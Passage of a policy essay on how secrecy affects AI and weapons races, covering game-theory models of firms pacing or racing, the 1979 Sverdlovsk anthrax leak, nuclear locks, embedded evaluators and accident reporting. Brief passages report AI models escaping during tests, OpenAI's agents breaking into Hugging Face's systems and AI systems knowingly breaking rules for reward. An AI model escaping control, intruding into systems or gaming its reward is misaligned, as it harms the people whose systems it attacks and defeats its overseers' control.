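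The rules probably explain some of this. Any lead guaranteed a win, which made the race as decisive as possible. Against a rival who played Safe in all nine rounds, a single Unsafe choice was therefore enough to win the whole prize instead of half. Even in the 90% group, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback.

In further analysis, a rival's latest choice had the strongest influence on what a player chose. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise an even chance of switching to about 65%.

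Falling behind had a smaller and less certain effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices ($p = 0.113$).

The effect also reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice. If the rival had just played Safe, each step ahead raised the odds of another Unsafe choice by about 19%. A simpler analysis that did not separate these situations found, if anything, slightly more Unsafe choices among players who were ahead. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as the causal effect of one round on the next.

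The stakes were also very different from those of a weapons race because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would endanger others to avoid losing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading AI language models used more extreme strategies than people did in a similar race, but this is weak evidence of how governments behave.

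Both players could always see each other's progress and previous choices, so the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. It suggests that a rival's precautions may matter more than its position. In the models, states learn each other's capability but choose their safety levels without first seeing what the other has chosen. A weapons test likewise can show that a state has succeeded without showing what precautions it took. A rival that sees only the success may assume that the winner cut corners, and do the same.

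## Whether secrecy prevents mutual restraint and outside checks

Two rivals that both fear an accident could each hold back, expecting the other to do the same. Both would be safer if they developed the technology only as fast as their safety work allowed. But each needs to know whether the other is holding back, and secrecy makes that hard to tell.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, examines whether two AI firms would hold back out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to. In its model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a constant speed $g$, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment, and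 the risk may rise the further the firm exceeds it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm with capability $A_i$ whose rival has capability $A_j$ earns profits at a rate of $e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$, where $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Its profits therefore rise with its own progress, fall with its rival's, and rise a little when both progress equally. Development costs nothing.

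The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to exceed the threshold. Suppose for simplicity that the disaster rate is a constant $\lambda$ everywhere above it.

- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not.

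A racing firm gains $1-g$ more capability each year than a pacing one. When both firms race, this adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to the growth rate of their profits. If the disaster rate is lower than that, both would rather race than pace. A leading firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more growth, $(1-g)\alpha$, by holding back, so holding back is worthwhile only at a higher disaster rate. When the disaster rate is between these two values, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

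For example, if $g=0.4$, $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ and the discount rate is 0.3, with time in years, the two boundaries are 0.15 and 0.30. At a disaster rate of 0.2, or one disaster every five years on average, pacing forever is worth five times a firm's current annual profit, and racing forever is worth four times that profit. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to.

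Restraint also has to begin early. In this example, two evenly matched firms that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety research can catch up within about ten months. If it needs longer, they lose too much by pausing, so they race on. When one firm is ahead, pacing may require it to give up its lead by waiting at the threshold until the other draws level.

The firms hold back only because they fear for their own profits. At a disaster rate of 0.1, both would race even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 63%. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

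### A lead that the rival cannot see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* first assumes that each firm can always see the other's capability. It then adds a deployment lag, so a firm's internal model becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only after a fixed time $L$.

A firm that exceeds the pace $g$ can now gain a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival notices. If $g$ is 0.4 and the lag $L$ is half a year, a firm racing at full speed develops 0.5 units of capability while its rival develops 0.2, which gives it a lead of 0.3 units. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed. In the example, this lead makes the cheating firm's profits about 8% higher than in a level race, for as long as no disaster happens.

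Whether a firm gains by breaking the pace depends on both the lag and the disaster rate. At a disaster rate of 0.2, breaking the pace is worth $10-6e^{-0.1L}$ times current annual profit, where $L$ is the lag in years, and keeping to it is worth 5 times. With a lag of half a year, breaking the pace is worth only 4.3 times annual profit, so both firms can keep to it. With a lag of two years, the value rises to 5.1 and pacing can't last. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can last for other disaster rates.

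| Disaster rate above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.16 | 4 months |
| 0.20 | 22 months |
| 0.25 | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 or more | Any |

In this model, secrecy prevents restraint only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is slight, the firms race even without secrecy. If it is severe, each firm keeps to the threshold even if the other might be cheating, because going above it would put its own profits at too much risk.

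Openness does not guarantee restraint either. Joint racing is an equilibrium however long the detection lag is, so two firms that can observe each other perfectly may still race because each expects the other to. The paper also assumes that both firms know the length of the lag and always discover cheating when the lag ends. A firm that could not rule out a longer lag would have more reason to worry.

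The assumption that an internal model is harmless until its owner deploys it is more doubtful, because American models escaped during tests in 2026. If unreleased models can cause a disaster, a firm that races in secret faces the danger sooner, which should discourage it from doing so. But its rival then faces a danger it doesn't know about and can't respond to.

The paper models firms that maximise profits, and it suggests only in a footnote that the results might apply to the United States and China. In the model, nobody wins the race, and a lead only brings somewhat higher profits. A state that expected a short lead to settle its rivalry for good would gain far more than 8% by cheating, so it could be trusted only if the lag was much shorter. A military programme might also have a lag of several years. But a state has more to lose than profits, which should make it more careful.

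*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make governments more secretive, which would hamper public debate and joint work on safety. If so, rivals that start to race will find it harder to stop. The paper also observes that AI development is not yet as secretive as the nuclear race was.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

Secrecy can also stop outsiders from checking whether dangerous work is safe, and from learning what went wrong when it was not. In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million with a military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19, in its south. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected a leak from the laboratory.

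In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States, describing 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Several of the American scientists who heard them found the account plausible but wanted more evidence, and after the Soviet Union collapsed they could look for it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes visits in 1992 and 1993, when local medical officials told the researchers that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. The researchers worked instead from a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, and from gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews.

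Meselson and colleagues identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and worked out where 66 of the 77 had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of Monday 2 April and very rarely during the rest of the month. Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes for army reservists inside it, which began that Monday. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern. They concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory.

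It is less clear that secrecy caused the leak. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives a similar account, saying the machines ran for several hours without the filter. Workers in an open factory could make the same mistake. Alibekov worked in the civilian part of the programme, not the military part, so he may have been repeating what others told him.

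Secrecy may have contributed less directly, by keeping out foreign inspectors who might have objected to handling anthrax upwind of a crowded neighbourhood. The Soviet Union could hardly invite them into a place that made biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had banned. But even regular inspections would probably not have caught a filter that was missing for a few hours.

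There is better evidence that concealment made the outbreak worse. According to Alibekov, the staff discovered their mistake shortly afterwards. The first victim on record fell ill on 4 April, and doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Meselson and colleagues give the date of first symptoms for 50 of the people who died, and 27 of those fell ill on 12 April or later. *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance* puts the most common incubation period in the outbreak at nine or ten days, with a range of two or three days to just over six weeks. An honest warning on 3 April would therefore have given doctors about a week to get antibiotics to people in the strip before most of the victims fell ill. Some of those people would have had to take them for more than a month.

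Instead, health workers gave antibiotics to the households of people who were ill. They also disinfected kitchens, burned uninspected meat at roadblocks and put up posters warning against eating it. Some of these measures would have made sense even if they had known the truth. From the middle of April, clinics offered a vaccine to healthy adults in the district where most of the victims lived, and about 80% of the 59,000 eligible people received at least one dose. The armed forces took little or no part in this work. The officials in charge may not have known about the leak, and nobody can say how many lives a warning would have saved.

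Because of the concealment, no detailed public account of the accident appeared for fifteen years, and scientists elsewhere learned little that could help them prevent a similar leak. The American government still had good reason to suspect a secret weapons programme. Western newspapers reported the outbreak within a year, which further damaged relations that were already getting worse. American intelligence then looked again at satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring of 1979, and found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

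### Showing a lock without showing the weapon

The Soviet government could not have warned the public honestly without admitting that it was making a banned weapon. Such an admission is itself a demonstration and can encourage or alarm a rival as much as a test does. States that want to reassure each other or help each other avoid accidents therefore need ways to discuss safety that reveal little else.

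In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The first went on weapons stationed in Europe, where allied troops or a rogue officer might have seized one. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

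This disclosure did the United States very little harm. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, and a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The Soviets learned that such locks were feasible and that the Americans thought them worth the expense, but not how to build one. The Soviet Union later adopted its own locks, but it would have wanted to stop its officers from firing without orders regardless of what the Americans did.

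Handing over the lock itself would reveal much more, since it connects to the circuits that arm the weapon. Someone who understood the lock might learn how to bypass it. After 2001 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but did not supply these locks, citing legal restrictions. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

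The locks are an unusually easy case. They protect a finished weapon from unauthorised use, and would have done nothing about a missing filter. Safety can be hard to separate from performance when a technology is still in development. For example, training an AI model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways but also more useful, so a company that shares the method helps its competitors.

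### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also share useful technology in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes such a pact between two states that are working towards a major breakthrough, without knowing how far away it is. On the way they make smaller discoveries, which are valuable but sometimes cause accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both race from then on.

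The leader can then expect to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives tested technology without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent because only one state is trying out new discoveries.

When the stakes are high, the pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, both states accept the pact when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather race. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough about losing and would rather stop sharing. If defeat is made much less harmful in the same example, the leader refuses the pact at any gap.

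A leader can persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing knowledge in cases where offering money would fail. If the leader paid, its advantage would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race if the leader stops sharing.

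The pact can survive a good deal of secrecy. Even if the laggard can do research without the leader noticing, it will choose not to if the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or damaging, since it will receive the leader's older discoveries anyway. If instead the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to hand one over at fixed intervals. But a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing that the laggard lacks, and the pact then collapses because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

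Hidden progress does less damage here than in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms that pace together both expect to stay level. Here the laggard has already agreed to let the leader have the main prize, so it loses little if the leader is secretly closer to the breakthrough.

However, *The IAEA Solution* treats only one side's actions as hidden at a time, and it assumes that both states know the size of the gap when they make the agreement. If secrecy hides the gap, neither state can tell whether an agreement is possible. They might then need a demonstration to reach one, even if they could maintain it without another demonstration.

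The paper's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first discussed only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within ten years, objected to a permanent division between those that had the weapons and those that did not. The final text of 1968 therefore promised countries without the weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

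Historians disagree about how much the promise of technology contributed. *The IAEA Solution* acknowledges one historian's argument that the United States did not consider itself bound to help the treaty's members and helped some countries that stayed outside. The paper also cites evidence that countries which receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek the bomb, which suggests that sharing civilian technology can help a state develop weapons. However, it cites evidence that countries that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme.

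The treaty offers a way to check on restraint without much disclosure. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine a country's civilian nuclear sites, and other governments can rely on their conclusions without visiting the sites themselves. The United States and China have no comparable bargain for AI. The American government did nearly the opposite of what the treaty requires when it cut off foreign access to Mythos.

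### Evaluators inside AI companies

An outsider who works inside an AI company can see a model long before its release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that such embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the deployment lag, and cites METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, as an example. In May 2026, METR published a pilot study of the risks from companies' internal AI agents. In September, when Dario Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

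To support pacing, evaluators would have to tell rivals promptly when a company had exceeded the agreed level. If they report only to the company, or only on its precautions, its rivals learn nothing new about its progress and the lag stays the same. In the example with a disaster rate of 0.16, a lag of six months makes pacing impossible, but a report every three months would make it possible again.

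Such a report could be limited to whether the company was above or below the agreed level, with no description of its methods. Even so, if a company had passed the level, its rivals would learn that the next step was feasible, perhaps months before they could have seen it for themselves. Evaluators in American companies also cannot tell those companies anything about secret work in China, or reassure the Chinese government about secret work in American government laboratories.

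Safety checks may not slow a race. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan (2026) concludes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord will not slow the companies, because each still gains as much as before from being first.

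Gan models three companies during the period in which AI advances from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months if the companies race, and 69 months if a common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, sets the share of computing power each can use to make models more capable. The probability of a catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, but leaving it free to race, lowers the probability only from 75% to 54%.

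These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced the racing behaviour he had assumed. Still, the figures show how a safety audit could do what it was designed to do and leave most of the danger.

Full openness works much better in Gan's model. If every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead of the others. Each would also bear the full danger that its research created, because its discoveries would make everyone's models more powerful. The companies would then voluntarily slow to the pace set by the common rule.

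This differs from the contest models, in which news of a success can bring a discouraged rival back into the race, because Gan's companies are all racing already and none doubts that the goal is reachable. Gan notes that published findings would reach other countries too, which the model leaves out. Real companies also publish late and keep some research secret. Immediate publication gives away more than any other way of reassuring a rival, because it discloses the methods themselves.

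### Reporting accidents

AI companies have so far been more open about some of their accidents than the Soviet Union was about Sverdlovsk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and on 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and METR published an independent investigation. By October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* had cited both as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward.

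OpenAI's rivals also learned from the incident that its agents could break into a real company. OpenAI had not planned this demonstration, and it could hardly have kept the attack secret, because the victim had noticed it. An accident that stayed inside a company's own computers would be a harder test of its openness.

Companies can report accidents to a government in confidence. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state can then act on a report without showing competitors what the model can do. But other developers may repeat a mistake they never heard about, unless the state passes on a summary detailed enough to be useful.

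A government that warns a hostile state about an accident may have to reveal information it wants to keep secret from that state. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Its most valuable use might be to explain, before the other side retaliates, that an attack by an escaped AI agent was not deliberate. A government could send a warning and a list of the systems at risk without revealing how it built the agent. But the other side might not believe that the attack was an accident without some account of what the agent was and how it escaped.

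Such a channel needs rules on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. Even with rules, a government will be tempted to stay silent about an accident that would expose a programme it denies having, as the Soviet government did in 1979. It has less reason to stay silent once its rival has seen the damage, but a warning is less useful by then.
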